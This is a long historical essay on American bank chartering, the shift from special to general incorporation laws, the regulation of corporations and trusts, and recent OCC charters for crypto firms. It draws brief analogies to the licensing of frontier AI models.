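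These explanations are compatible. Fraud best fits the failures in Michigan and Minnesota, and falling bond prices fit those in Wisconsin and Indiana. Jaremski's argument is the most troubling for general licensing because it implies that the safety condition itself caused some of the failures. The law made every bank hold the same kind of asset, which exposed them all to the same shock.

A published condition protects the public only if it reflects the actual risk. Michigan's law required banks to have coin on the day of the inspection, but the risk was that they couldn't pay the week after. Minnesota valued bonds at face value instead of market price. A license for frontier models could fail in the same way if it relied on something easy to count, such as the computing power used in training, when the danger came from what the model could do. If every developer has to pass the same test,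 a gap in it affects all their models at once.

New York had the advantage of being able to correct its conditions for every free bank at once. After the early failures, the legislature stopped accepting the bonds of other states. Seventeen states eventually copied the law, most of them in the 1850s. By then they could learn from New York's mistakes, but at least one, Minnesota, did not.

### Examiners and national banks

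The 1838 law relied on collateral partly because few people trusted inspection. New York's bank commissioners visited the Safety Fund banks at least every three months, yet they missed the insolvency of several that failed between 1840 and 1842. According to Dewey and Chaddock, the commissioners complained that they often lacked the power to act until it was too late. The legislature abolished them in 1843. A committee of the Assembly reasoned that honest bankers did not need commissioners and that dishonest ones could get around them. Dewey and Chaddock think this was unfair. The state returned to supervision in 1851, when it created a banking department.

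During the Civil War, the federal government combined the two approaches. A law of February 1863 set up a bureau in the Treasury under a comptroller of the currency, and the National Bank Act of June 1864 replaced that law but kept the bureau. Any five people could form a national bank if they had the required capital, which ranged from $50,000 in small towns to $200,000 in large cities. The comptroller could refuse a bank if he suspected its founders had an illegitimate purpose, but Congress did not ask him to judge whether a town needed another bank. Once open, a bank had to admit federal examiners.

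The act also fixed the weakness in the bond requirement. A national bank could use only federal bonds, and it received notes for at most 90 percent of their value. On those terms, the banker in the earlier example would have received $45,000 in notes for $50,000 in bonds, so the bonds could have lost a tenth of their value before noteholders were at risk. The Treasury also promised to redeem a failed bank's notes in full, whatever the bonds sold for. In 1865 Congress taxed state bank notes at 10 percent, which drove them out of circulation.

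Noteholders were now safe, but more and more customers kept their money in deposits and paid by check, and the bonds didn't protect depositors. The banking panics of 1873, 1893 and 1907 were largely runs by depositors, including other banks that kept their reserves in New York. The bond requirement had addressed the main risk of the 1830s quite well, and Congress had improved it, but banking had since shifted from notes to deposits.

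### The return of official judgment in 1935

About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and many people blamed how easily small banks had opened in the previous decades. Congress also had a new reason to care who ran banks after it created federal deposit insurance in 1933. The Banking Act of 1935 required federal officials to consider a new bank's capital, management and earnings prospects, and the "convenience and needs" of its community, before insuring it. Officials could now turn away a qualified group with enough money because they thought the town had enough banks.

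The economist Sam Peltzman, in *Entry in Commercial Banking* (1965), estimated that the new policy cut the formation of banks roughly in half. He allowed for changes in how profitable banking was, but he compared two very different periods, and investors who remembered the Depression may have been wary of banks regardless of the policy. The estimate also doesn't show whether the banks that never opened would have been good ones. Some would surely have failed, but the reduced competition benefited every bank that was already open, much as scarce charters had a century earlier.

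Approval also depended heavily on the official in charge. James Saxon, who became comptroller in 1961, approved new national banks far more readily than his predecessors had, although the statute had not changed.

*"Special," Vestigial, or Visionary?* (Hockett and Omarova, 2016) describes the requirements for a bank charter today. The organizers must submit a business plan, financial projections, and personal information that establishes their competence and integrity. They must also prove that they have enough capital and show that the bank will serve its community. A chartered bank can engage only in listed activities, and it can lose its charter if it breaks the conditions. All American corporations were once subject to similar rules, and banks are among the few that still are.

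Hockett and Omarova explain the exception by the way banks create money. When a bank lends a shopkeeper $10,000, it creates the money by adding $10,000 to the shopkeeper's account, and the shopkeeper can spend it like any other money. If the bank lacks the reserves to settle the payment, the central bank has to supply them, so the government's credit in effect backs a private decision to lend. A bank is therefore something like a franchise that the public grants for a public purpose and can take back.

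This is a good argument for regulating banks more strictly than shoe shops, but a weaker one for judging each applicant individually, because capital rules, examinations and limits on activities can apply equally to every bank that opens. Individual judgment is most useful where character matters and is hard to write into a rule, and it is least useful and attracts the most lobbying when officials decide how many banks a town needs. Hockett and Omarova also call the free banking era notoriously turbulent, which describes Michigan much better than it describes New York in the 1850s.

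### Trust charters for cryptocurrency firms

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which Congress created in 1863, still decides on national bank charters one at a time. Since late 2025 it has approved a series of cryptocurrency firms as national trust banks, which are limited banks that mainly hold and manage assets for customers. On December 12, 2025, the OCC (2025) announced conditional approval for five firms and said it had applied the same standards as to any other applicant. According to a later OCC letter, the five were Ripple, BitGo, Paxos, Fidelity Digital Assets and First National Digital Currency Bank. Bridge followed in February 2026.

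World Liberty Financial, which President Trump founded with his sons and other partners, applied for a charter in January 2026. It sells a stablecoin called USD1, a digital token that customers can exchange for a dollar. A stablecoin is much like a free bank's note, since both are private promises to pay, backed by reserves. World Liberty relied on BitGo to issue USD1, and a charter would let it issue the token itself.

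Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee in 2026, had asked the OCC about this possibility the previous July, and the agency had declined to answer "hypothetical questions". She objected again once the application was filed. American Banker's *OCC won't delay World Liberty Financial charter review* reported that the comptroller, Jonathan Gould, refused to postpone the review, which Warren called "a sham". In February, news reports said that a company linked to the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. Warren then sent another letter, available on the committee's website, asking for the confidential parts of the application and any communications between the OCC and the White House.

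The OCC gave its conditional approval on August 14. ABC News' *Trump-linked crypto venture World Liberty Trust granted bank status in unprecedented move* (2026) reported that this was the first time a company owned by a sitting president's family had received bank status. An entity affiliated with Trump and members of his family owns 38 percent of the new bank, and Trump appointed the regulator who approved it. The White House responded that there was no conflict of interest because the president's assets are in a trust his children manage.

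As a condition of the approval, the bank must keep at least $20 million in high-quality capital, Banking Dive reported. Ledger Insights' *OCC grants World Liberty Trust a preliminary trust charter, with notable smallprint* reports that three indirect investors also had to promise not to seek board seats or try to influence management, and that Eric Trump signed one of the promises.

This differs from the Albany Regency's system because the OCC approved several of World Liberty's competitors first, so it was not keeping the market closed for the president's family. The available facts don't establish that World Liberty got special treatment, but they can't rule it out either, because nobody outside the agency can tell whether a stranger with the same application would have received the same answer in seven months. New York's comptroller had much less to decide under the 1838 law. If a governor's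 son had brought in enough approved bonds, the comptroller would have had to hand over the notes, and anyone could have checked that the bonds were there.

Individual review did let the OCC demand promises specific to this applicant, which a general rule might not have included. But even under a general rule, an agency whose head the president had appointed would still have to supervise the bank after it opened.

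## How American states banned special charters

New York's law of 1838 opened only one industry in one state, and legislatures across the country still spent most of their time on special laws. Special laws apply to named persons, firms or places, while general laws apply equally to everyone in a broad class. Lamoreaux and Wallis sorted the acts that Indiana's legislature passed in five sample years between 1830 and 1850 and found that special laws made up 77 to 91 percent of each year's total.

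Many of these laws had nothing to do with business. *States, Not Nation* (Lamoreaux and Wallis, 2016) gives examples from Pennsylvania's 1831–32 session, when the legislature legitimated one man's two sons, annulled a marriage and gave three Revolutionary War veterans pensions of $40 a year. Other special laws granted valuable privileges such as corporate charters. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Lamoreaux and Wallis report that nearly 40 percent of the 550 acts Indiana passed in a single year benefited particular people or organizations, and that most of those granted such privileges.

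Legislatures could decide each case separately without examining it. Lamoreaux and Wallis (2025), in *General Laws and the Emergence of Durable Political Parties*, describe how, from 1844, Pennsylvania's House set aside one day a week to vote on private bills without debate. A single objection could take a bill off the list, but members rarely objected because they had their own bills to protect. By the late 1860s the legislature was passing more than a thousand special laws a year and can't have studied many of them.

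### The debt crisis and Indiana's constitution of 1851

State canal debts eventually discredited this system. New York's Erie Canal earned so much in tolls that the state suspended its property tax in the 1820s, and other states borrowed heavily to build canals. Borrowing appealed to legislators because taxpayers would owe nothing unless a project failed. In Indiana, the promoters of a canal across the middle of the state won votes by adding so many local projects to their bill that people called it the Mammoth Internal Improvement Bill. Most districts got something, so few legislators had a reason to ask whether the state could afford the total.

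In the autumn of 1839, canal construction stopped in Indiana, Illinois and Michigan, and European investors grew wary of American state bonds. Eight states and the Territory of Florida defaulted in 1841 and 1842. Two of the nine eventually repaid everything with interest, two negotiated a reduction, and five refused to pay some or all of what they owed.

*Economic Crisis, General Laws, and the Mid-Nineteenth-Century Transformation of American Political Economy* (Lamoreaux and Wallis, 2020) argues that the defaults broke the political elite's resistance to reform. People had resented legislative favoritism for years, and now they could blame it for their taxes. At Indiana's constitutional convention of 1850 to 1851, one delegate said that special and local laws had "heaped upon us burdens of taxation for no good purpose."

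The charters were only loosely connected to the debt. Indiana had built its canals with public money, so a ban on corporate charters would not have prevented the default. But the delegates blamed the same trading of favors for both the Mammoth bill and the charters. Most of the new state constitutions dealt with debt separately, requiring legislatures to levy a tax for any new borrowing and get the voters' approval.

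Indiana's 1851 constitution stopped the legislature from passing special or local laws on a list of subjects, including divorces, name changes, roads, court procedure and taxes. The delegates approved the list 91 to 16. The next section required that "all laws shall be general, and of uniform operation throughout the State" on those subjects and any others where a general law could apply. A separate article banned special charters for businesses, except for a state bank. The constitution also forbade the legislature to give any citizen privileges "which, upon the same terms, shall not equally belong to all citizens."

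Uniform laws could still be deeply unjust. The same constitution prohibited Black people from moving to Indiana and denied the vote to those who already lived there.

### Why an optional general law was not enough

Many states began by passing general incorporation laws while still letting their legislatures grant special charters. By 1860, 27 of the 33 states had a general incorporation law for manufacturers.

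Pennsylvania passed a general incorporation law in 1849, and fewer than a dozen companies used it over the next five years. In 1855 alone, the legislature passed 196 special bills that chartered business corporations or amended their charters. Many of those bills concerned kinds of business that the general law did not cover, but Lamoreaux and Wallis find that a significant number gave companies privileges they could not have obtained otherwise.

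The general law limited how much a manufacturer could borrow and how much land it could own, and did not let it buy shares in other companies. An iron company that wanted to build a railroad or invest in one therefore needed a special act. In 1855, for example, the legislature allowed the Sharon Iron Company to buy stock in the Pittsburg and Erie Railroad. Companies with friends in the legislature could escape restrictions that still applied to their competitors. The economist Henry Carey later complained that the restrictions sent businesses to the legislature and so contributed to its corruption.

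A general license for AI models would have the same weakness if large developers could negotiate separate terms with officials. The published conditions would then apply mainly to companies without the influence to get better terms.

Special charters and general laws existed side by side for decades. Hamill (1999), in *From Special Privilege to General Utility*, found that more than 90 percent of states had general incorporation laws by 1875, but counted 19,998 special charters granted from that year through 1996. Many of them created towns and other public bodies. According to Lamoreaux and Wallis, roughly the first 25 years of her data include 8,075 charters for private organizations, of which 3,550 went to transportation and communication companies and 2,336 to banks and insurers.

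Favoritism was only one reason why special charters lasted so long. The legal historian Willard Hurst attributed their persistence largely to inefficiency. Some companies also needed powers that a general law could not easily grant, such as the right to take land along a particular railroad route. In Massachusetts, almost no banks used the general banking law of 1851, because the legislature already granted special charters routinely.

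### Corporations in Ohio and New Jersey

Lamoreaux and Wallis try to measure what special charters cost the economy by comparing states that banned them early with states that banned them late. Ohio banned them in 1851. New Jersey had a general law for manufacturers from 1846 but kept granting special charters until it banned them in 1875. In the ten years after the Civil War, Ohio formed 2.2 times as many corporations as New Jersey. During the 1880s the ratio fell to 1.5.

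The first ratio means little by itself because it doesn't account for the two states' populations. Ohio had about 2.7 million people in 1870, nearly three times New Jersey's 0.9 million. Even before its ban, New Jersey was therefore forming more corporations per person than Ohio.

The change over time is better evidence. New Jersey formed an average of 145 corporations a year from 1866 to 1875, most of them by special act, and 386 a year from 1880 to 1889. Combined with the two ratios, those figures imply that Ohio's annual average rose about 80 percent, from about 320 to about 580. If New Jersey had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about 265 a year, so roughly half of its actual increase was in excess of Ohio's growth rate.

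That half is a reasonable guess at the upper limit of the ban's effect, though New Jersey's economy may have outgrown Ohio's for other reasons, such as its position next to New York City. The averages also leave out the years just after 1875, when relatively few companies incorporated because they were unsure how the new system would work. The comparison has to stop in 1889, when New Jersey rewrote its law to attract companies from other states. After Pennsylvania's ban in 1874, its incorporations seem to have caught up with Ohio's in much the same way, but the records have gaps.

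Small companies made up much of the growth. Over the last third of the century, the share of new corporations with less than $100,000 in authorized capital rose from about 10 percent to three-quarters in Maryland, and from about half to 90 percent in Texas. This fits the idea that special charters had mostly kept out people without money or connections, although small companies may also have had less need to incorporate in the 1860s.

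### What happened to special laws

The evidence that the bans reduced special legislation is much stronger than the evidence about economic growth. Indiana required general laws from 1851, and neighboring Illinois did so from 1870. Counts by Lamoreaux and Wallis show that special legislation fell sharply in each state soon after its own reform.

| State and year | Laws passed | Special laws | Special laws as a share of the total |
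|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana, 1840 | 307 | 237 | 77% |
| Indiana, 1850 | 550 | 491 | 89% |
| Indiana, 1855 | 114 | 17 | 15% |
| Indiana, 1865 | 156 | 31 | 20% |
| Indiana, 1875 | 158 | 32 | 20% |
| Illinois, 1861 | 536 | 429 | 80% |
| Illinois, 1865 | 843 | 758 | 90% |
| Illinois, 1871 | 241 | 32 | 13% |
| Illinois, 1875 | 90 | 13 | 14% |

If a change in the economy or national politics had caused Indiana's drop, Illinois should have seen one in the 1850s too, but its legislature kept passing more special laws for another twenty years. Illinois's constitution had restricted special charters since 1848, which shows that a ban on charters alone could do little.

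Legislatures could still try to write a law in general terms that fitted only one beneficiary, so the rule needed enforcement, which Pennsylvania's judges provided. The state's legislature sorted cities into classes by size, and Philadelphia was alone in its class, so any law for that class applied only to Philadelphia. The state's supreme court allowed this, but in 1889 it struck down a scheme with seven classes and called such devices "a mere pretext" for special legislation. Apart from the laws on cities, Lamoreaux and Wallis found little evasion in the Pennsylvania statutes and court decisions they examined.

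### Why politicians gave up special laws

Parties in New York had kept the charter system because it gave them favors to hand out. Historians disagree about why so many politicians nevertheless later voted to abolish special laws.

The debt crisis explains the early bans on special charters quite well. Ten states adopted such bans between 1845 and 1851. Five of them had defaulted, and two more, New York and Ohio, had narrowly avoided default. The crisis is a weaker explanation for the broader requirement that all laws be general, which most states adopted in the 1870s or later, a generation after the defaults.

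Mendenhall and Hall (2025), in *Railroads and American Institutional Change*, doubt that moral outrage had much to do with the bans. They note that the surviving complaints about special laws come overwhelmingly from politicians, and that in Maryland there is no record of anyone outside the 1864 convention caring about the issue. In their view, legislators wanted to move into a more profitable line of work. A constituent could get a divorce or a charter through almost any legislator, so competition kept the price of such favors low. Railroads and other big companies would pay far more to shape the regulation of a whole industry, or to avoid it. But a legislator who stopped doing small favors would lose votes to one who kept doing them. A constitutional ban solved this problem by making all legislators stop at once, much as a cartel limits its members' output.

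To test the idea, Mendenhall and Hall followed 48 states and 20 territories from 1830 to 1920. After controlling for population, territory and nationwide changes from year to year, they found that a doubling of a state's railroad mileage was associated with a 2.4 percentage point increase in the probability that it had a broad ban on special laws. Mileage doubled many times in every state, so they calculate that railroads could account for an increase of 20 to 40 points over the period. The number of telegraph stations had no clear effect, which they take as a sign that railroads mattered as big businesses rather than as a means of communication. But their telegraph data end in 1862, before most of the bans.

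The older account could also explain the railroad result, since more railroads meant more valuable favors for legislatures to grant and so more for everyone else to resent. New England also fits the theory poorly. It was one of the first regions to build railroads, yet five of its six states never adopted a broad ban. Lamoreaux and Wallis describe Pennsylvania's local representatives as gatekeepers for bills affecting their districts, which does not sound like the open market in favors that Mendenhall and Hall assume.

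Lamoreaux and Wallis offer a third explanation in their study of Pennsylvania, where the demand for reform came from the top of the ruling Republican Party. The party never won more than 52.6 percent of the vote in a statewide election between 1865 and 1872, and a feud between two of its leaders, Andrew Curtin and Simon Cameron, was dividing it. Special laws made the feud worse because they let local bosses reward their own followers without help from the state leadership.

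In October 1870, the Union League of Philadelphia, an influential Republican club, called for a convention to end special legislation. Its spokesman, Charles Gibbons, counted 81 general laws and 1,274 special ones in 1868, and denounced corporations for buying favors. Lamoreaux and Wallis find his indignation hard to take seriously, because most of the club's founders were financiers, railroad magnates, manufacturers or large merchants, whose businesses had benefited from special laws. But they note that business leaders had begun to complain about the cost. Legislators reportedly introduced "pinch" bills to threaten a company until it paid to have them dropped.

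The new constitution of 1873 banned 26 types of special and local law. The Democrats, who had depended on local favors because the Republicans controlled most government jobs, fell from nearly half the seats in the state senate to about a third. Cameron's faction gained most, since it controlled thousands of federal jobs in the state and could use them to discipline the party.

This account of Pennsylvania is convincing, but Lamoreaux and Wallis acknowledge that they cannot yet show the same motives in other states. The causes probably differed between the two waves of reform, with debt more important around 1850 and party discipline or railroads more important after the Civil War. Public anger alone does not seem to have been enough. In Pennsylvania, at least, special laws ended when the party in power decided it would be stronger without them.

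### Lobbying over general laws

Before the bans, a company would usually lobby for a bill of its own. Afterward, companies in the same industry shared an interest in the wording of general laws, and they organized and spent money together to influence it. They also gave more to election campaigns, because party leaders needed new sources of funds. Lamoreaux and Wallis accept that corruption may have grown worse in some respects.

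A general law can still greatly favor one group. In 1885 Pennsylvania prohibited the sale of anything designed to take the place of butter or cheese made from pure milk. The act's stated purpose was to protect public health, and it applied to everyone in the state, but dairy farmers stood to gain from it at the expense of margarine makers.

General laws made it easier for opponents to organize. Few people had enough at stake to fight a special charter for one iron company, but a law for all railroads affected every farmer who shipped grain. Farmers' groups won laws regulating railroad rates in many states, and labor unions had some successes later. Party leaders also found it harder to win votes for a bill by offering local exemptions. In 1868, Philadelphia's Republicans had held up a statewide voter registration law until they got separate rules that put their own bosses in charge of the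 city's voter rolls. Under Pennsylvania's new constitution, any such concession would have had to apply more widely. As a result, broad laws became difficult to pass, and for some years the state's legislature mostly stuck to narrow or uncontroversial subjects.

Many individual decisions also moved out of the legislature. Courts took over divorces, and state commissions took over railroad rates, which is why Mendenhall and Hall regard special legislation and administrative agencies as partial substitutes. The wording of the general law determined how much room for favoritism remained. Ohio's banking law of 1851 provided that state officials "shall furnish" a certificate to any company that filed the right documents, which left them no discretion. Other laws let local governments choose who would build roads or run ferries, and city political machines became notorious for selling those contracts.

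A constitutional ban on special laws therefore does not prevent case-by-case approval by an agency. The state bans also did not apply to Congress. *States, Not Nation*, a later essay by Lamoreaux and Wallis with the same title as their 2016 paper, notes that Congress kept exempting favored companies from its own general laws and made no serious effort to limit the practice until 1946. Even if Congress had copied Indiana's rule, the rule would not have covered the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, because that order came from an agency.

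### When special laws can be justified

A complete ban on special laws also blocks the ones that do good. *Legislative Design and the Controllable Costs of Special Legislation* (Zoldan, 2019), a law review article, tries to separate the good ones from the bad. Zoldan argues that special laws are harmful when they come from a corrupt process, are badly drafted, treat people unequally without a good reason, or take over the work of courts and executive officials. They can be justified if they deal with a problem found in only one place, serve a public purpose, correct an inconsistency that the general law created, or help people who have too little political power to get the general law changed.

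Zoldan's main example of a special law is one Maryland passed for the carmaker Tesla. Like many states, Maryland required manufacturers to sell cars through dealers. The new law let a manufacturer sell directly to customers if it had no dealers in the state and dealt only in electric cars or other vehicles that do not burn fossil fuel. Tesla was the only company that fit this description. The legislature also limited the number of licenses to four, and the traditional carmakers accepted the exemption on the understanding that only Tesla would get it.

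The statute does not name Tesla, so it looks like a general law. Lawmakers could do the same with AI by setting a threshold for computing power or revenue that only one developer meets. Checking whether a law is general therefore means asking who qualifies now and whether anyone else could later.

Zoldan prefers procedural safeguards to a complete ban, and suggests that legislatures require a supermajority for special laws, give the public notice and a chance to comment, or publish an official statement of each law's purpose. New York required a two-thirds vote for bank charters, but this did not end favoritism, which is a reason not to rely on a supermajority. Requiring notice and a stated purpose would have made it harder for Pennsylvania's legislature to hold weekly votes on bills that nobody debated. These two requirements would also suit an agency that approves AI models one at a time,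 because a rejected developer could compare the agency's reasons for refusing its model with the reasons for approving a competitor's.

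## What happened to oversight once any business could incorporate

Under special chartering, the act that created a company was often also the main law governing it. Once founders could create a company by filing papers, states could no longer set terms for each company in this way. Historians disagree about how much control states lost. Some think corporations largely escaped public control. Others think special charters had provided little control in the first place, and that states regulated business better after they stopped granting them.

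### What a special charter controlled

A special charter fixed how much capital a company could raise and what it could do. It might also limit how long the company lasted and how much land it owned. Hamill notes that some charters added a monopoly or the power to take private land. *Nineteenth-Century Jurisdictional Competition in the Granting of Corporate Privileges* (Butler, 1985) reports that early charters for manufacturers usually required the factory to be in a particular town. Many also denied the company limited liability, under which shareholders can lose only what they invested.

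Charters for bridges, turnpikes and canals often controlled prices too. In 1785, Massachusetts chartered a company to build a bridge over the Charles River. The charter set the tolls, required the company to pay Harvard College £200 a year, and let it collect tolls for forty years, after which the bridge would pass to the state. The legislature later extended the term to seventy years.

Special charters gave the state more control over a company only when legislators wanted it. Legislators could also use them to loosen the terms, as Pennsylvania's did for the Sharon Iron Company. Butler finds that special charters also let companies avoid filing annual reports and spared directors personal liability for debts. Between 1858 and 1875, New Jersey created 1,455 corporations by special charter and only 361 under its general laws.

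### How states enforced charters

Courts enforced charters mainly through two tools. One was the rule that a corporation could do only what its charter allowed. Keller (1997) contrasts this with the English common-law assumption that a corporation could do anything its charter did not forbid. Lawyers call an act beyond a company's powers *ultra vires*. If a turnpike company agreed to buy a cotton mill, for example, a court might refuse to enforce the contract.

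The other tool was *quo warranto* (Latin for "by what authority"), a suit to revoke the charter. In such a suit, the state challenges a party's right to hold an office or a franchise, as *Quo Warranto in Missouri* explains. If the state wins, the court usually removes the right but sometimes imposes a fine instead.

Revocation could destroy a company, and judges did not allow it for every breach. In *The State vs. The Real Estate Bank*, a case from the 1840s, the Arkansas Supreme Court held that the bank's failure to pay interest on state bonds was not grounds for revoking its charter. The state could sue for the money like any other creditor. But a bank that handed all its assets to trustees for the benefit of its creditors risked losing its charter.

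Outside banking, often nobody had the job of looking for breaches. Suing to revoke a charter was the classic way to enforce the charter system, but states did this most aggressively in the late 1880s and the 1890s, against large industrial combinations, when that system had already begun to disappear. By then, many corporations had formed under general laws, including Standard Oil, the main target.

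### Dartmouth College and the right to amend

A state could not always change a charter it regretted granting. In 1816, New Hampshire's legislature tried to turn Dartmouth College into a state university by rewriting the college's 1769 royal charter and enlarging its board. The old trustees sued. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court held that the charter was a contract and that the Constitution forbade the state to impair it. The same reasoning protected business corporations.

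States responded by reserving the right to amend charters. A New York statute of 1828 allowed the legislature to alter, suspend or repeal any later charter. Under an earlier act, the private stockholders of a company partly owned by a city chose nine directors and the city chose four. A law of 1867 changed those numbers. The stockholders challenged the law and elected nine directors anyway, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1872 that the legislature had reserved the power to make the change.

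Lamoreaux (2023) explains in *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age* that the new state constitutions of the mid-nineteenth century generally applied the same condition to general incorporation laws. Without it, a general law could prevent a state from changing its terms later, just as a special charter could. Ohio's banking act of 1845 promised that banks formed under it would pay a fixed share of their profits in place of other taxes. When Ohio later tried to tax them more heavily, the Supreme Court held that the promise was a contract.

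The reserve clause gave states the legal power to amend a charter, and they could include one whether the charter was special or issued under a general law. But general laws made the power much easier to use, since a legislature could change the terms for every company with one act. Butler reports that some businessmen preferred special charters for this reason. They feared that a future legislature might tighten the general law, but doubted it would pass hundreds of separate acts against individual companies.

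### The case that public control ended

The strongest argument that general incorporation ended public control is that it removed the legislature's bargaining power. A group may accept public duties if it needs an act of the legislature to incorporate, but if it can incorporate by filing a form, it has no reason to accept any duty that the law does not impose on everyone.

Evidence from Britain supports part of this argument. Kaja (2026), in *Essays in law and finance*, studied 260 British royal charters, about a quarter of those granted since 1155. All of them stated a public purpose. Some also let the Crown revoke the charter or claim assets from the company, usually gold or silver paid in return for the grant. Kaja calls such obligations the state's "asking price" for incorporation.

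From 1844, British businesses could incorporate by registration, and from 1855 they could get limited liability the same way. Profit-seeking companies then mostly stopped applying for royal charters, while universities and professional bodies kept applying. New charters still contain public duties, but they mostly go to organizations that would have served a public purpose anyway.

Kaja tries to measure the change with an index of seven features that made a charter valuable to its recipient, such as a monopoly or the absence of a revocation clause. The average score fell from 2.77 for charters before 1856 to 2.12 for later ones. The index is crude because it counts monopolies and penalties for infringing them as separate features, although charters that granted a monopoly almost always set such penalties. The fall may therefore show little more than the disappearance of royal monopolies.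 The sample also includes 107 educational institutions but only 50 companies and banks, because many short-lived businesses left no records. The charters state the Crown's demands but don't show how often it enforced them.

Britain is a more telling case because no rival state was luring its companies away. Registered companies there still had to state their purpose, and in 1875 the House of Lords held that a company could not act outside it. But the founders now wrote the purpose themselves, so their lawyers began listing every business the company might enter. This suggests that general incorporation can weaken control over purpose even without competition between states. A general license for AI models would invite the same response if it held developers to the uses they listed in their own applications.

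### New Jersey, Delaware and the competition for charters

In the United States, companies could also choose which state to incorporate in. Butler argues that a legislature had nearly a local monopoly over charters until railroads created national markets and the Supreme Court decided *Paul v. Virginia* in 1869. The Court upheld Virginia's special restrictions on insurers from other states, but Butler stresses that lawyers took the decision to mean a state could not exclude an out-of-state corporation from interstate business. A company could then incorporate in the state with the most favorable law and operate elsewhere.

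New Jersey was the first state to exploit this on a large scale. Its general law of 1875 set no limit on capital and let people from anywhere form a company there, as long as it kept an office and an agent in the state. In 1888 the legislature made mergers easier and allowed some corporations to own shares in others, which most states prohibited. The next year it broadened and clarified the rules at the urging of James Dill, a New York lawyer. Dill also organized a firm that advertised New Jersey to out-of-state businesses and handled their paperwork.

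New Jersey charged these companies fees and an annual tax on their capital. Butler cites an 1894 estimate that companies operating mainly in New York paid for almost all of New Jersey's state budget. In 1892, New York granted General Electric a special charter to keep it from incorporating in New Jersey.

Other small states joined in, since the same revenue covered more of a small budget. West Virginia charged very little and did not require companies to keep records or an agent in the state, so even its own courts could not be sure of reaching them. One legal writer of the time called the state a "snug harbor for roaming and piratical corporations". The loose rules also made investors wary and limited West Virginia's success.

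Delaware copied much of New Jersey's law in 1899, in places almost word for word, and charged lower taxes. A Delaware court then ruled that New Jersey's precedents would guide its reading of the new law, so companies could predict how it would work. Few companies moved at first because changing states was expensive. But in 1913, Governor Woodrow Wilson persuaded New Jersey to pass strict antitrust measures known as the Seven Sisters Acts, and corporations left for Delaware. New Jersey repealed the acts in 1917 but did not win the companies back.

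Justice Louis Brandeis gave the best-known criticism of this competition between states in his partial dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933), where he called it a race "not of diligence but of laxity." Florida had taxed chain stores more heavily if they operated in more than one county, and the majority struck down that part of the tax. Brandeis thought a state could use such a tax to hold back large corporations. He surveyed the old limits on corporations' size and powers and argued that the leading industrial states had dropped them because companies could escape by incorporating elsewhere, not because the states thought the limits undesirable.

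*Birth of the Modern Corporation* (2018) argues that the right to own other corporations helped make companies largely independent of public control.

Butler is much more favorable to the competition among states. He cites a study finding that moving to Delaware did not reduce shareholders' wealth and may have increased it. This reasonably answers the charge that managers used lax laws to exploit shareholders. But it does not answer Brandeis, who also worried about customers, workers and small competitors, since a merger that creates a monopoly can make shareholders richer at everyone else's expense.

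### The case that general laws made regulation possible

Lamoreaux and Wallis argue in their Cato Institute summary that states had little control over corporations even before general incorporation, because governments could do little to regulate companies created through political deals, whatever restrictions the charters contained. The politicians responsible for enforcing a charter might be the ones who had used it to reward a supporter, and a company in trouble could ask its friends in the legislature to amend it.

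Under general laws, regulation no longer depended on these individual bargains, but governments could still regulate business. In *Democracy, Capitalism, and Equality*, Lamoreaux and Wallis write that an open economy can have many limits on business, as long as everyone faces the same ones.

The statutes themselves support this argument. Lamoreaux compares the general laws for manufacturers in Massachusetts, New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Ohio, Illinois and California. Counting from her tables, and using the later law where a state passed two in the first period, the number of these seven states with each restriction changed as follows:

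| Restriction | Laws of 1848–1857 | Laws of 1870–1879 | Modern laws, 1890–1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum capital | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Limit on borrowing | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Limit on the company's life | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Annual filing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rules for shareholder voting | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Most of the early laws limited how much a company could borrow and how long it could exist. The laws of the 1870s kept most of these limits. Many also let shareholders cast all their votes for one candidate, which gave small shareholders a better chance of electing a director. State constitutions added more restrictions, such as Wyoming's rule confining each corporation to one general line of business.

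Officials did very little to administer the early general incorporation laws. Lamoreaux finds that applications received almost no review, and some local officials filed them with the land deeds. Legislators assumed that companies would obey the law because a company that broke it could lose its charter, and its directors could become liable for its debts.

### Railroad commissions

States had to do more to oversee railroads, because shippers and passengers had to pay a railroad's prices every day and often had no other way to send goods or travel. Massachusetts created a railroad commission in 1869 that relied mainly on investigation, advice and publicity. Illinois set up a stronger one in 1871 and in 1873 told it to draw up schedules of maximum rates. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about grain warehouses, the Supreme Court upheld a state's power to limit such prices.

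Much railroad traffic crossed state lines, and in 1886 the Supreme Court held that states, and therefore their commissions, could not regulate rates on those journeys. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission the next year, but in 1897 the Court ruled that the commission had no authority to set future rates. Congress did not give it the power to set maximum rates until 1906.

The commissions only partly support Lamoreaux and Wallis's argument. General laws helped farmers to organize, but states could regulate without them, as New York had done with its Safety Fund banks. Massachusetts created its railroad commission even though, as Lamoreaux notes, it never banned special charters. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that general laws made regulation easier than the claim that they made it possible.

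The rate commissions had one great advantage over charters in that they could reconsider their rates as traffic and costs changed, while a toll written into a charter could become too high or too low.

### Antitrust law and the trusts

Standard Oil found a way around Ohio's corporation law in the early 1880s. In 1870 it had about 4 percent of the country's oil refining capacity. It gained control of many competitors, but Ohio did not let one corporation hold shares in another and made mergers difficult. Standard's lawyers therefore had the shareholders of each company exchange their shares for certificates from a single board of trustees. The trustees could then elect every company's directors, although the companies remained legally separate. Through this "trust", Standard controlled about 90 percent of the country's refiners.

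Other industries copied the trust. Several states passed laws against combinations that restrained competition, and Congress followed with the Sherman Act of 1890. State attorneys general also brought quo warranto suits, which were easier to win because the state only had to show that a company had exceeded its powers by joining a trust, not that the trust had harmed competition.

These suits usually succeeded, but winning in court did not always change how the business worked. In 1888 a New York senate committee made the trust agreements public. Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, read Standard's agreement and sued to dissolve the company. In 1892 the state's supreme court ordered Standard to leave the trust but let it keep its charter, and Standard evaded the order. New Jersey's new law then made a safer structure available to the trusts, in which a single holding company could buy the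 shares outright. Most of the big combinations gradually reorganized there.

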